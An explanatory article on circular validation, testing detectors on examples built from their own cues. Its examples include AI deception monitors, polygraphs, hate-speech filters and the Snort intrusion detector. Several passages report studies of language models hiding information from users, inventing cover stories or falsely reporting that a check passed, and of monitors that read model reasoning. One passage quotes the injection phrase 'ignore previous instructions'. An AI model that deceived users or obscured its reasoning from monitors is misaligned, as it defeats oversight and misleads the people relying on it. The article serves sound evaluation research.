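# Circular validation: testing a detector on examples built from its own features

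## What does it mean to validate a detector, and where can the test become circular?

A detector is any procedure for deciding whether some condition is present in a case, such as a spam filter, a blood test, a polygraph examination or a program that monitors a computer network for intruders. Before people rely on a detector, someone has to validate it by testing it on cases where they already know the right answer. Validation is circular when the examples, the right answers or the choice of cases depend on the detector being tested. The detector can then score very well even if it can't find what it was built to find.

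Suppose a company keeps transcripts of an AI model's work, each containing the user's request, the reasoning the model wrote before answering, and the final answer. The company wants to find the transcripts in which the model misled its user, so an engineer writes a filter that flags every transcript containing a phrase such as "the user won't notice". This is a crude version of the deception detectors that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), three Google DeepMind researchers, discuss in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They point out that testing any such detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they argue that the field currently lacks them.

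### The parts of a test

The target condition is what the engineer wants to find, a model misleading its user. The cue is what the filter responds to, the phrase. The difficulty is that either can occur without the other. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) includes a case study of a model that acknowledged in its reasoning that it was hiding information from the user and planned a cover story. In another case, the reasoning contained no admission, and the model described its concealment as offering "a different perspective". A phrase filter has a fair chance of catching the first case and almost no chance of catching the second. Conversely, a model that compresses an image and remarks that the user won't notice the loss of quality has used the cue but has very likely misled nobody.

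A stimulus is any transcript written or chosen to test the filter. The criterion is the standard for deciding whether the model misled the user in each stimulus. One of the labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a paper on deception in language models, could serve as the criterion. Under that rule, an answer counts as deceptive only if it clearly contradicts the model's settled reasoning, would leave the recipient with a materially false belief, and comes with further evidence that the misrepresentation was deliberate. In the paper's example, a model concludes in its reasoning that a required check failed and that the failure should stay hidden, then assures the recipient that the check succeeded. The rule doesn't mention any particular phrase, so a labeller can apply it without knowing that the filter exists.

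With a criterion in hand, every transcript falls into one of four cells. Here are some invented counts for 1,000 transcripts, 50 of them misleading:

| | Model misled the user | Model did not mislead the user |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags the transcript | 20 | 19 |
| Filter does not flag it | 30 | 931 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the target condition that the detector flags. Here it flags 20 of the 50 misleading transcripts, so its sensitivity is 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the target condition that the detector flags, here 19/950, or 2%. The pass rate is the share of all test cases on which the detector gives the expected answer, here (20 + 931)/1,000, or 95.1%.

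The 95.1% is barely above the 95.0% that a filter would score if it never flagged anything. Sensitivity alone can also mislead. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by an American scientific committee, gives the example of a guesser who picks 80% of cases at random and calls them positive. The guesser's sensitivity is 80%, and so is the false-alarm rate. Anyone judging a detector needs both numbers, so the test must include both positive and negative cases. If the engineer tests the filter only on 50 misleading transcripts, the pass rate is the sensitivity on those 50, and the false-alarm rate can't be calculated because the test includes no transcripts that aren't misleading.

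### Verification and validation

Engineers have long separated two questions that a test can answer. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes the computer scientist Barry Boehm's 1984 version, in which verification answers "am I building the product right?" and validation answers "am I building the right product?" The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, gives more exact definitions. Under its entry *2.44 verification*, there must be objective evidence that an item "fulfils specified requirements". Its entry *2.45 validation* adds that those requirements must be "adequate for an intended use", and gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water that may also be validated for human serum. Validation is therefore always specific to a use, so a detector validated in one setting has to be validated again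 for another.

A wearable medical sensor could pass verification perfectly and still be useless for recognising a disease. *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)* (Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues, 2020) proposes a scheme in which an engineer verifies an accelerometer by shaking it on a bench at a known acceleration and comparing the readings with that value. Clinical validation generally requires groups of patients with and without the condition of interest.

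Verifying the phrase filter means feeding it text that contains each phrase on its list, perhaps with odd capitals or a line break in the middle, and checking that it raises a flag. This is worth doing because a typo in a search pattern can silently disable a rule. Validating the filter means finding out whether it picks out transcripts in which the model misled someone. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute is now revising, calls for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and a list of the filter's own phrases does not represent them.

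Problems arise when someone reports a verification as a validation, an easy mistake because both produce a percentage. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025) describes a case from neuroscience, in which Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima published a method for reconstructing images from brain activity. Their algorithm adjusted each reconstruction until it matched a set of target features, and they then scored the reconstructions on those same features. The reanalysis repeated the procedure with a version of the method that left out essential visual information. When it scored the results by pixel correlation, which the algorithm had not optimised, accuracy fell to near chance. The original kind of score had confirmed that the algorithm did what it was designed to do, but gave little evidence that the images resembled what they should.

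### Three routes into the test

A test is circular when its stimuli, its labels or its choice of cases depend on the detector's own cues or outputs.

The most obvious way for a test to become circular is through its examples. The engineer writes fifty transcripts of a misleading model and puts "the user won't notice", or something close to it, into each one. This can happen in good faith, because the engineer used the same idea of what a misleading model sounds like to write first the phrase list and then the transcripts. The test doesn't measure how often real misleading transcripts contain the phrase, so the filter's score can be much higher than its real sensitivity.

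*EurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery by AI agents, reproduces an example under the label "risk of circular validation". Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, was studying how the human brain represents the properties of objects, using a simulator instead of a real brain. It had no photographs, so it made drawings and supplied the ratings of what they showed. In its write-up, the model noted that features such as curvature, texture and colour varied together with the ratings in a way "I imposed by drawing". For example, if it drew animals rounder than tools, a response to roundness would look like a response to animals. The model warned that the exact numbers would differ on photographs but still expected the general structure to carry over, although results from the drawings could not establish that.

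A detector can influence the labels it is tested against, even when every example is real. For instance, annotators might see the filter's highlighted phrases while deciding which of 1,000 real transcripts misled the user. Medical researchers call the extreme form incorporation bias, where the result of the test is part of the standard used to judge it. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, give an obvious example from search engines. BM25 is a standard formula for ranking documents against a query. If researchers defined BM25's top ten documents as the relevant ones, and then counted how many of BM25's top ten were relevant, the answer would always be ten.

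Subtler leaks are harder to prevent. The rule from *Confidently Deceptive* mentions no phrase, but it requires evidence that the model meant to mislead, and it assigns ambiguous cases to a category called "none". This caution is reasonable, since the alternative is to call honest mistakes lies. But the clearest evidence of intent is a model writing that it intends to hide something, which is roughly what the filter searches for. A labeller who follows the rule will probably confirm the cases where the model states its intent and label as "none" some of the cases where it describes its concealment in milder terms, which biases the labels towards the filter's cue.

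The last way the test can become circular is through the choice of cases. This happens when only flagged transcripts go to a human reviewer and the engineer reports the share that the reviewer confirms. With the counts above, the reviewer would see 39 transcripts and confirm 20 of them. The reviewer would never see the 30 misleading transcripts that the filter missed, so even a careful review could not find them.

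The US Department of Energy's polygraph screening of its employees had much the same problem. Officials told a National Research Council committee that 85 of the first 2,000 people tested had shown a "significant response", and that all 85 had then admitted to a minor security infraction. Some representatives of the programme took this as a sign of high accuracy. The committee objected that there was no comparison group, because nobody had put the same pressure on the people who passed. People had repeatedly told the committee that hardly anyone with a security clearance avoids minor breaches of the rules. If so, the same questioning might have drawn many admissions from those who passed, and each of those would count as a miss.

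The labels in that programme were also inconsistent. Agency officials said the screening was meant to find serious breaches, and by that definition the 85 were false alarms, unless they were hiding a serious offence. Yet examiners seemed to count an indiscretion such as "pillow talk" as a correct detection if the polygraph had flagged the person, and as a correct pass if it had not. If the label depends on the polygraph's result in this way, the polygraph can hardly be wrong about anyone who has been indiscreet.

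### Train-test overlap and double dipping

Two better-known faults resemble circular testing closely enough that people mix them up, and the usual remedies for them do not work here.

Train-test overlap means using the same items to fit a model and to score it. A flexible enough model can memorize the answers. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues show in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) that with 100 data points and 100 measurements on each, a flat boundary can always separate two groups perfectly, even if both come from the same distribution. Overlap is one kind of data leakage, which Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), sort into eight types, from textbook errors to open research problems. They checked studies that predict civil wars, a field where many believed complex models far outperformed older statistical methods,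 and found errors that readers could not have caught from the papers alone.

The phrase filter is a list an engineer wrote by hand, so it has no training data that could overlap with the test set, but its test can still be circular. Dietz and colleagues also list circularity and the leaking of test sets into training as separate faults in their catalogue.

Double dipping, or circular analysis, means using the same data both to select something for study and to test a claim about it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated it on brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two tasks. They used all the data to pick out the voxels (the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain) that responded differently between conditions, then split the data into a training half and a test half. A classifier could identify both the kind of object and the task from brain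 activity with more than 90% accuracy, when chance was 50%. The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they selected the voxels without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers dropped to chance. On the real scans, the classifier could no longer identify the task, while its accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but remained significant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also reviewed 134 brain-imaging papers published in five prestigious journals in 2008 and found that 57 contained at least one circular analysis.

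Fresh data fixes double dipping because the false result depends on noise that won't recur. It fixes train-test overlap because a model cannot have memorised items it has never seen. It does not fix a circular test, because the link between the cue and the right answer is systematic and recurs in every new batch. The engineer can replace the fifty transcripts with fifty new ones that have different users, different tasks and no sentences in common, and the filter will do just as well, because the new transcripts also contain "the user won't notice".

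The same circularity occurs on a larger scale in medical data. Doctors currently define sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly by a rise of at least two points in a score calculated from measurements such as creatinine, bilirubin and urine output. Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, cite an overview of 22 sepsis-prediction studies, 21 of which took their labels from fixed rules of this sort. The data sets in such studies also contain the measurements used in the rules, so a model can learn to repeat the calculation. Hagmann and Riezler tested this on the liver and kidney parts of the score and found that the models had recovered the definition and ignored every other clinical measurement. Such a model will be nearly perfect on new patients if the defining measurements are available. It fails when they are missing or incomplete, which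 is one of the situations where a doctor might want its help.

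## Why does a detector score well on examples built from its own cues?

How much a circular test inflates the phrase filter's sensitivity depends mainly on the filter's coverage, which is the share of real cases of the target condition that contain the cue.

### Splitting sensitivity into two parts

Let T mean that the model misled the user, C that the transcript contains the cue, and D that the filter fires. Sensitivity is then P(D | T), the probability of D given T. Some misleading transcripts contain the cue and the rest don't, so sensitivity is a weighted average over the two groups:

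P(D | T) = P(D | C, T) × P(C | T) + P(D | not C, T) × P(not C | T)

The coverage, P(C | T), depends on how models write when they mislead people, so the engineer can't raise it by fixing typos in the search patterns.

If the engineer puts one of the filter's phrases (C) into every positive example (T), then P(C | T) is 1 within the test and P(not C | T) is 0. The detection rate, P(D | T), therefore equals P(D | C, T), the rate at which the filter recognises its own phrases. The test checks whether the filter does what it was built to do, but the score would be the same whether 90% or 5% of real positives contained those phrases.

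The false-alarm rate splits in the same way:

P(D | not T) = P(D | C, not T) × P(C | not T) + P(D | not C, not T) × P(not C | not T)

An engineer writing examples of honest behaviour will probably leave out "the user won't notice" because it sounds guilty. This sets P(C | not T) to 0 and removes every hard negative. A hard negative contains the cue but lacks the target condition, like the earlier transcript about the compressed image. Without hard negatives, the test can only detect the filter's accidental false alarms.

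### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the cue is any wording that expresses the thought "the user won't notice." The filter's patterns match 95% of texts with the cue and accidentally match 2% of texts without it, whether or not the model misled anyone. In real use, the cue appears in 40% of misleading transcripts and 5% of the others.

Real sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.380 + 0.012 = 0.392.

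The real false-alarm rate is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.0475 + 0.0190 = 0.0665.

In the circular test all the positives contain the cue and none of the negatives do, so the same sums give 0.95 and 0.02.

Suppose the filter runs on 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 (1%) are misleading. It catches about 39 of them and wrongly flags about 658 of the other 9,900 (9,900 × 0.0665), so only 39 of its 697 flags, or 5.6%, are correct. Someone relying on the circular test would expect 95 correct flags and 198 false ones, making 32% of the flags correct.

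| | Circular test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Positives that contain the cue | 100% | 40% |
| Negatives that contain the cue | 0% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.392 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.02 | 0.0665 |
| Share of flags that are correct, at 1% prevalence | 32% | 5.6% |

On real transcripts, the filter's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate is 0.3255, which equals (0.95 − 0.02) × (0.40 − 0.05). The first bracket measures how well the filter detects the cue, and the second measures how much more common the cue is in misleading transcripts than in honest ones. A circular test overstates this difference because it replaces the second bracket with 1. If the cue were equally common in both kinds of transcript, the second bracket would be zero and the filter would do no better than flagging transcripts at random, but a circular test would still give a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate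 of 0.02.

The drop from 32% to 5.6% comes more from the hidden false alarms than from the missed cases. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* argues that, for programs that watch computer networks, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor when the target is rare. A prevalence of 1% is also a reasonable assumption. According to AEI, an American think tank, OpenAI found deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of responses from its 2025 model o3 and 2.1% of those from GPT-5-thinking. The monitor OpenAI used was right in 81% of its flags and caught 84% of cases. If those two figures hold at a prevalence of 2.1%, the monitor's false-alarm rate is about 0.4%, far below either figure for the phrase filter.

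### How low coverage can be

People tend to overestimate coverage because the words they would use seem like the obvious ones. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested this with lawyers who were using keyword search on about 40,000 documents to defend a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers had asked for at least 75% of the relevant documents on each question, and the search continued until they stated in writing that they were satisfied. Blair and Maron then sampled documents the searches had missed and had the lawyers judge them blind. The searches had found an estimated 20% of the relevant documents on average, which is likely too high because the sampling covered only part of the collection.

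One request concerned an accident. Critics called it an "accident", while those who were personally involved, and perhaps to blame, preferred words like "difficulty" or "unfortunate situation". The minutes of one meeting opened with "we all know why we're here". Searching for misconduct by its vocabulary is therefore unreliable, because the people with the most to hide had the most reason to avoid the obvious word. For another request, the searchers had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that turned up relevant documents.

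Blair and Maron also explained why tightening a search makes it miss so much. An engineer who is tired of 658 false flags might require two cues instead of one. If each cue appears in 40% of misleading transcripts, independently of the other, only 16% contain both. In their version, a searcher also has to think of each term. If the chance of thinking of a term and the chance that a relevant document contains it are each 0.7, a search that requires five terms finds less than 3% of the relevant documents.

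With AI models, coverage also depends on which model the detector monitors. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often models acknowledged in their reasoning that a hint in the question had influenced their answer. The average across 12 models was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second way of judging the same behaviour gave an average of 82.6%, so measured coverage also depends on the judge. Following a hint is different from misleading a user, but if the phrase filter's coverage varied as widely, its sensitivity would range from 39% on one model to 86% on another, and the circular test would give 95% for both.

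Training can also change coverage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) used an AI monitor that read the private reasoning of a customer-support model but not its final answer. The monitor was supposed to flag a case only if the reasoning showed that the model knew of a product defect and planned to deny it. After researchers trained the support model to reason more openly, the monitor's average sensitivity rose from 38.6% to 92.6% in scenarios that produced deception both before and after the training. The improvement came from the support model. Training that made its reasoning less open could presumably reverse the improvement, and a test set in which every example spells out the plan would show neither change.

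Medical researchers call this kind of dependence a spectrum effect. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* credits Ransohoff and Feinstein with first reporting, in 1978, that a test's sensitivity can differ between groups of patients, for instance by how severe the disease is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that an estimate from a narrow group is still valid for that group. Likewise, the filter's 95% is the correct sensitivity for misleading transcripts that contain the cue.

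Narrow test sets can also make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes an evaluation built around cases its existing models handled poorly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, also from OpenAI, found that simulating a model's deployment predicted its rate of misbehaviour in use better than adversarially selected cases did.

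### What cue-free negatives hide

Tests of hate-speech filters show how many false alarms a circular test can miss. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses short sentences to test 29 separate abilities, 11 of which involve harmless text that resembles hate. When tested in December 2020, Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, correctly flagged 98.6% of sentences that openly expressed hatred of a group. It was right about only 15.6% of sentences that quoted hateful remarks to condemn them, and 3.8% of sentences such as "No [group] deserves to die". A test that combined only the openly hateful sentences with remarks about the weather would have missed these false alarms.

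More recent detectors vary a lot in how often they flag harmless text that contains their cues. *InjecGuard* (2024) studied guards, which are programs that protect AI models against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Attackers often write something like "ignore previous instructions", and some guards had learned to treat the word "ignore" itself as an attack. The paper introduced NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts containing such trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of the NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Two other guards, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, flagged none of the NotInject prompts.

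The worked example assumes that the filter responds to the cue in the same way whatever the model did, and those two guards break that assumption. A detector that takes context into account can have a high P(D | C, T) and a low P(D | C, not T), in which case hard negatives lower its score only slightly. But a test needs hard negatives to distinguish such a detector from a plain word list.

### Partly circular tests

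Many tests are only partly circular, because only some of their positive stimuli contain the cue. If a share m of the positive stimuli contain it, the phrase filter's measured sensitivity is 0.02 + 0.93m. Sensitivity rises linearly from 2% to 95% as the writer adds the phrase to more of these stimuli, even though the filter doesn't change.

Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, ran a close equivalent with Korean dialects. Licences forbid redistributing Korean dialect recordings, so Han trained language models on artificial dialect, made by rules that put regional word forms into standard Korean. A scorer then counted regional words in the models' output. On Han's scale, 0% is the model before any dialect training and 100% is a model trained on real dialect. The scorer measures how well a model writes dialect, so it isn't a detector in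 the usual sense, but it also works from a list of cues.

One of the scores came out at 119.3%, so the artificial dialect had apparently taught the model better than the real thing. Han checked the scorer's word list and found that the rules could produce every word on it. Han then left the models and their outputs alone and changed only the words that the scorer counted:

| Share of scored words that the rules could produce | Median score |
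|---|---|
| 0% | −54.8% |
| 25% | −0.9% |
| 50% | 32.8% |
| 75% | 58.6% |
| 100% | 84.8% |

Scores at the bottom of this scale vary widely. Han drew 200 word lists at each level of overlap, and with no overlap the middle 95% of them gave scores from −191.4% to 9.5%. This is partly because the score's denominator is a difference that gets small there. With full overlap the range was 73.7% to 96.8%, so scores at the two ends of the scale clearly differ, even if those in neighbouring rows do not.

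Han also trained a new model after withholding a fifth of the dialect words from the rules. When the model was scored on those words alone, the word-count score fell from 91.8% to 8.1%. But scores rose slightly on three measures that didn't use the word list: understanding dialect, identifying its region, and similarity to dialect written by people.

### Why more stimuli don't help

Suppose the engineer repairs the patterns until the filter catches 200 out of 200 stimuli. This is a lot of evidence about how often the filter misses such stimuli. If it missed a proportion p of them, the chance of seeing no misses in 200 would be (1 − p) to the power of 200. This falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, so larger miss rates are hard to reconcile with the result. The rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a shortcut for this calculation. If something never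 happens in n cases, a 95% interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n, which here is 3/200, or 1.5%.

The bound applies to misses among transcripts that contain the cue. With coverage still at 40%, a filter that never missed the cue would have a real sensitivity of 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.412. If it missed 1.5% of the transcripts with the cue, the most the bound allows, its sensitivity would be 0.406. Either way, it misses about 59% of misleading transcripts. Writing 2,000 stimuli would shrink the bound to 0.15%, but the filter would still miss about 59%.

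200 passes are as likely if coverage is 5% as if it is 90%, because every stimulus contains the cue. The passes therefore give no reason to prefer either figure. Similarly, for drug trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for samples of more than 30 people, but also tells reviewers to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. For example, a trial that doesn't test patients' livers won't find liver damage, however many patients it includes.

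A small sample of real cases would be more useful. If someone found 20 misleading transcripts without using the filter, the filter would probably catch about eight of them. That result would give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, but it would rule out anything close to 98.5%. Finding the 20 transcripts is the hard part, and it requires a criterion independent of the filter.

### How a circular test can pick the wrong detector

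A circular test inflates each detector's score by a different amount, so it can also rank detectors incorrectly.

Imagine a second detector, also with invented numbers, that ignores phrases and compares the model's final answer with a log of its actions. It flags 70% of misleading transcripts and 3% of the others, whether or not they contain the cue. The phrase filter does better on the engineer's stimuli, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, so a company that relied on this circular test would buy the filter. In real use, the filter's sensitivity is 39.2% and its false-alarm rate is 6.65%, both worse than the second detector's. At 1% prevalence, about 19% of the second detector's flags would be correct, compared with 5.6% of the filter's.

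The phrase filter has the higher real sensitivity only if coverage is above about 73%, the point at which 0.02 + 0.93 × coverage exceeds 0.70. The acknowledgement rates in *Lie to Me* fall both above and below 73%, so which detector is better could depend on the AI model.

Röttger and colleagues show how much a detector's score can depend on the choice of test examples. On open hatred, Perspective scored 98.6% and a rival product, SiftNinja, scored 7.9%. On negated hate such as "No [group] deserves to die", Perspective scored 3.8% and SiftNinja 96.2%. SiftNinja did well there mainly because it flagged almost nothing.

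Rankings from one set of tests may not carry over to another, although most of the evidence comes from tests that are artificial or simply different, not strictly circular. *SPBench* (2026) compared how methods for processing seismic data ranked on synthetic and field recordings. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of methods keeps its order and −1 if every pair swaps. Tau was 0.49, 0.38 and 0.24 on three tasks. Ignoring ties, 0.24 means that about 38% of pairs swapped order. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) ranked six detectors of AI-generated video and found a correlation of only 0.26 between their ranks on a public benchmark and on the paper's own benchmark. Six detectors is a small sample, but the result gives little reason to rely on the public ranking when choosing one.

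Artificial tests don't always fail this way. *GraphUniverse* (2025) reports that its artificial networks ranked models in the same order as real data did, while an older generator, GraphWorld, gave some negative correlations with results on real data. Whether the rankings match depends on how well the artificial cases reproduce the features of real data that make some models perform better than others.

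Building a test around a detector can also put that detector at a disadvantage. A popular way to make a benchmark harder is to remove the items that are easy for a chosen model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that this can distort the ranking of models and make the benchmark unfairly hard for those that share a pretrained base with the chosen one.

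### When the inflation disappears, and what a failure shows

For the phrase filter, the circular test overstates sensitivity by 0.93 × (1 − coverage) and understates the false-alarm rate by 0.93 times the share of negatives that contain the cue. Both errors are small if nearly every real case contains the cue and hardly any other case does. With 98% coverage and the cue in 0.1% of negatives, the real sensitivity is 0.931 and the real false-alarm rate is 0.021, compared with 0.95 and 0.02 in the circular test. A program that stops card numbers from leaving a company in plain-text emails might come close to these conditions, because a leaked number has to appear in the email. But even with 98% coverage, only about 12% of flags would be correct at 1% prevalence if the cue appeared in 5% of negatives.

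A circular test gives useful limits even when coverage is low or unknown. As long as the cue makes the filter more likely to fire, the filter's real sensitivity can't be higher than its sensitivity on stimuli that all contain the cue, and its real false-alarm rate can't be lower than its rate on negatives that all lack the cue. So if the filter catches only 60% of the engineer's stimuli, it will catch at most about 60% of real cases.

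*A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors* (Amann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) tested four tools that look for programming mistakes, such as taking the next item from a list without checking that there is one. These tools learn what correct code looks like from examples and report departures from it. In one experiment, the researchers supplied crafted examples of correct code, so that no tool could fail for lack of them, and called the result an upper bound on sensitivity. The tools could find mistakes under those conditions, but their sensitivity was "extremely low" when they had to learn from ordinary software projects.

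A failure is therefore much more informative than a pass. Röttger and colleagues say the same of their own test: a good score shows only that a particular weakness is absent. SiftNinja scored 7.9% on open hatred, which is evidence of a fault even without a representative sample, because a hate-speech filter should catch the most blatant examples.

The main alternative explanation is that the test examples are faulty. An engineer might have mislabelled some transcripts, or written the cue in a form that no model would produce. Röttger and colleagues guarded against mislabelling by having five annotators label each of their 3,901 sentences. For 22 sentences, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers dropped those 22 and all others made from the same templates, 173 sentences in total.

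## What do intrusion detectors show about tests written from a detector's own rules?

Many intrusion detectors, programs that watch computer networks for attacks, store the cues they look for in a machine-readable file of rules, so another program can turn those rules into test examples. Researchers have done this with thousands of rules, and in one case they also tested the same detectors on real attacks.

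### How a rule becomes a test packet

A signature-based detector raises an alert when traffic matches one of its stored descriptions of attacks, called signatures. The other main kind, an anomaly detector, builds a model of normal traffic and flags departures from it. Snort is a free signature-based detector that examines packets, the small blocks in which networks carry data. *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing* (Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer, 2003) gives the example of a Snort rule that raises an alert only if a packet uses the UDP protocol, comes from port 60000, goes to port 2140 at one particular address, and contains the text "/bin/sh" in the first 20 bytes of its content.

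Anyone who can read an intrusion detector's rule can build a packet that triggers it. A program that does this automatically is called a stimulator. Mutz and colleagues first tried an existing stimulator, Snot, on the rules of Snort 1.8.6, a slightly newer version than the one Snot was written for. Snot triggered the right alert for 528 of 1,212 rules, or 43.6%. The score was low because Snot couldn't translate most of the newer rules, not because of a fault in Snort.

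The researchers therefore wrote their own stimulator, Mucus. For each rule, Mucus fills in the specified fields, copies in any required text and picks everything else at random. The result looks like an attack to Snort, but it can't harm the machine that receives it.

### 949 out of 949

Snort 1.8.6 came with 1,243 rules. Mucus translated 1,055 of them, and the other 188 used features it didn't support. Packets built from 106 of the translated rules did not consistently trigger them, so the researchers set those rules aside. They then ran packets for the remaining 949 rules through Snort 100 times, with new random values each time, and Snort raised the correct alert for every rule.

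Including the 106 rules lowers the score to 90%, and including every rule in the file lowers it to 76%. Only the rise from 90% to 100% depends on Snort's own output, because that step kept a rule only if Snort had recognised its packets. The test is therefore circular in both its examples and its choice of cases. Mutz and colleagues were open about this and called the experiment a baseline. They needed to know how reliably Mucus could trigger Snort before trying the packets on anything else. Snort's 100% sensitivity has the same explanation as the phrase filter's 95%, since every packet contained the cue.

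The researchers then repeated the experiment with one setting changed. Most internet traffic uses TCP, a protocol in which two machines open a connection before they exchange data. Snort can track connections and ignore TCP packets that don't belong to one. Mucus never opened a connection, so with tracking on, Snort flagged none of the 739 TCP packets. It still flagged the other 210. The pass rate fell from 100% to 22%, although the rules and the way Mucus built the packets hadn't changed.

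A company that chose its settings by this test would leave connection tracking off. Yet a good detector should arguably ignore stray packets, because doing so reduces false alarms. Under this test, every packet that doesn't trigger an alert counts as a failure, even though all the packets were harmless.

### A second detector on the same packets

Mutz and colleagues had planned to use each of several detectors to generate test packets for all the others. They asked three commercial vendors for their rules and offered to sign non-disclosure agreements, but all three refused, so Snort was the only source of rules. The researchers ran the 949 packets ten times, with new random values, against Symantec's commercial detector, Net Prowler, and averaged the results.

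| Protocol | Packets | Snort alerts, tracking off | Snort alerts, tracking on | Net Prowler alerts (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMP (control messages) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8.2 |
| TCP | 739 | 739 | 0 | 34.0 |
| UDP | 130 | 130 | 130 | 59.3 |
| Total | 949 | 949 | 210 | 101.5 |

Net Prowler alerted on 10.7% of the packets. This figure overstates how often it was correct, because the researchers could not see its rules and so counted every alert. Some alerts clearly matched the attack that the packet imitated, while others were unrelated to it.

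The test traffic contained no real attacks, so the results don't measure what share of attacks either detector catches. Mutz and colleagues therefore describe Net Prowler's alerts as false positives, and the same logic applies to Snort's. On that reading, the false-alarm rates are 100% for Snort and 10.7% for Net Prowler. Snort's rate is about nine times higher, which would look like an advantage if the figures were mistaken for detection rates.

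Neither reading predicts how the products would do on a working network, where hardly any harmless traffic would happen to fit Snort's rules so exactly. Mutz and colleagues say that Mucus is unsuitable for measuring the rate of false positives or false negatives. They hoped instead to learn about Net Prowler's design. Its low figure may mean that it is good at telling an imitation from an attack, or that it has no rules for most of the attacks that Snort's rules describe. Net Prowler would raise few alerts in either case, so testing it with more packets of the same kind could not show which explanation is right.

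### Seven real attacks

To find out which explanation was right, the researchers collected seven real attacks from the internet and tested both detectors on each attack and its Mucus imitation.

| | Imitations flagged | Real attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Snort | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Net Prowler | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

Net Prowler missed both the real and imitation versions of five of the attacks, which suggests that it had no rules for them. For another attack, it flagged the real version but not the imitation, while Snort flagged both. Mutz and colleagues concluded that Net Prowler was more robust for that attack. In a comparison using only imitations, Net Prowler would have appeared to miss the attack and Snort to detect it.

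Some attacks could not succeed because the target machine didn't have the vulnerable software installed. The researchers still counted them as attacks, reasoning that a detector should report an attempted break-in. This criterion is reasonable and doesn't depend on either product's rules.

The choice of attacks does depend on Snort's rules, because the researchers needed a corresponding rule for each of the seven to build the imitation. This excluded every attack that Snort had no rule for, and those are the ones it would be most likely to miss. Having a rule doesn't guarantee that Snort will catch the real attack, so the seven successes are some evidence of the quality of those rules, but they don't show how many of the attacks in circulation had one. The sample is also tiny. A detector that missed 35% of the attacks it had rules for would still have about a 5% chance of catching all seven.

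The choice of attacks probably lowered Net Prowler's score. If the researchers had started from Net Prowler's rules and collected seven attacks to match, Net Prowler might well have detected more of them than Snort. Testing one detector on attacks chosen from another's rules mostly measures how much the two sets of rules overlap. This can help a company that already runs Snort see whether a second product would add anything, but it can't show which product finds more attacks.

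### What a detector's own rules can test

Computer Weekly's *How to test Snort* says that the way to test Snort depends on your intent. Packets built from Snort's rules are the right material for finding out whether those rules work as written.

In *Intrusion Detection System (IDS) Testing with a Packet Stimulator System*, Massicotte (2007) tested five versions of Snort, each with 2,500 to 3,200 rules, at the Communications Research Centre, a Canadian government laboratory. He gave each version only packets built from its own rules. His stimulator treated a rule as a logical expression in which every condition must hold. It generated packets using more than ten strategies and recorded for each test whether Snort should raise the alert.

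The failures were the useful results, as in any circular test. Massicotte found eight configuration problems, all apparently connected with a component that tidies up web requests before Snort compares them with its rules. Some rules, for example, could never fire in Snort's default configuration because they looked for "GET" or "HTTP" in a web address after the component had removed those words. An administrator who saw these rules in the rule file could easily have assumed that they were working. Massicotte could not say whether other rules covered the same attacks, and he did not establish the cause of some of the problems.

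Finding dead rules with real attacks would be slow, because a tester would need a working attack and a machine vulnerable to it for each of about 3,000 rules. Massicotte notes that sets of real attacks are often small and cover few kinds of target. A stimulator can check every rule automatically and repeat the check for each new version.

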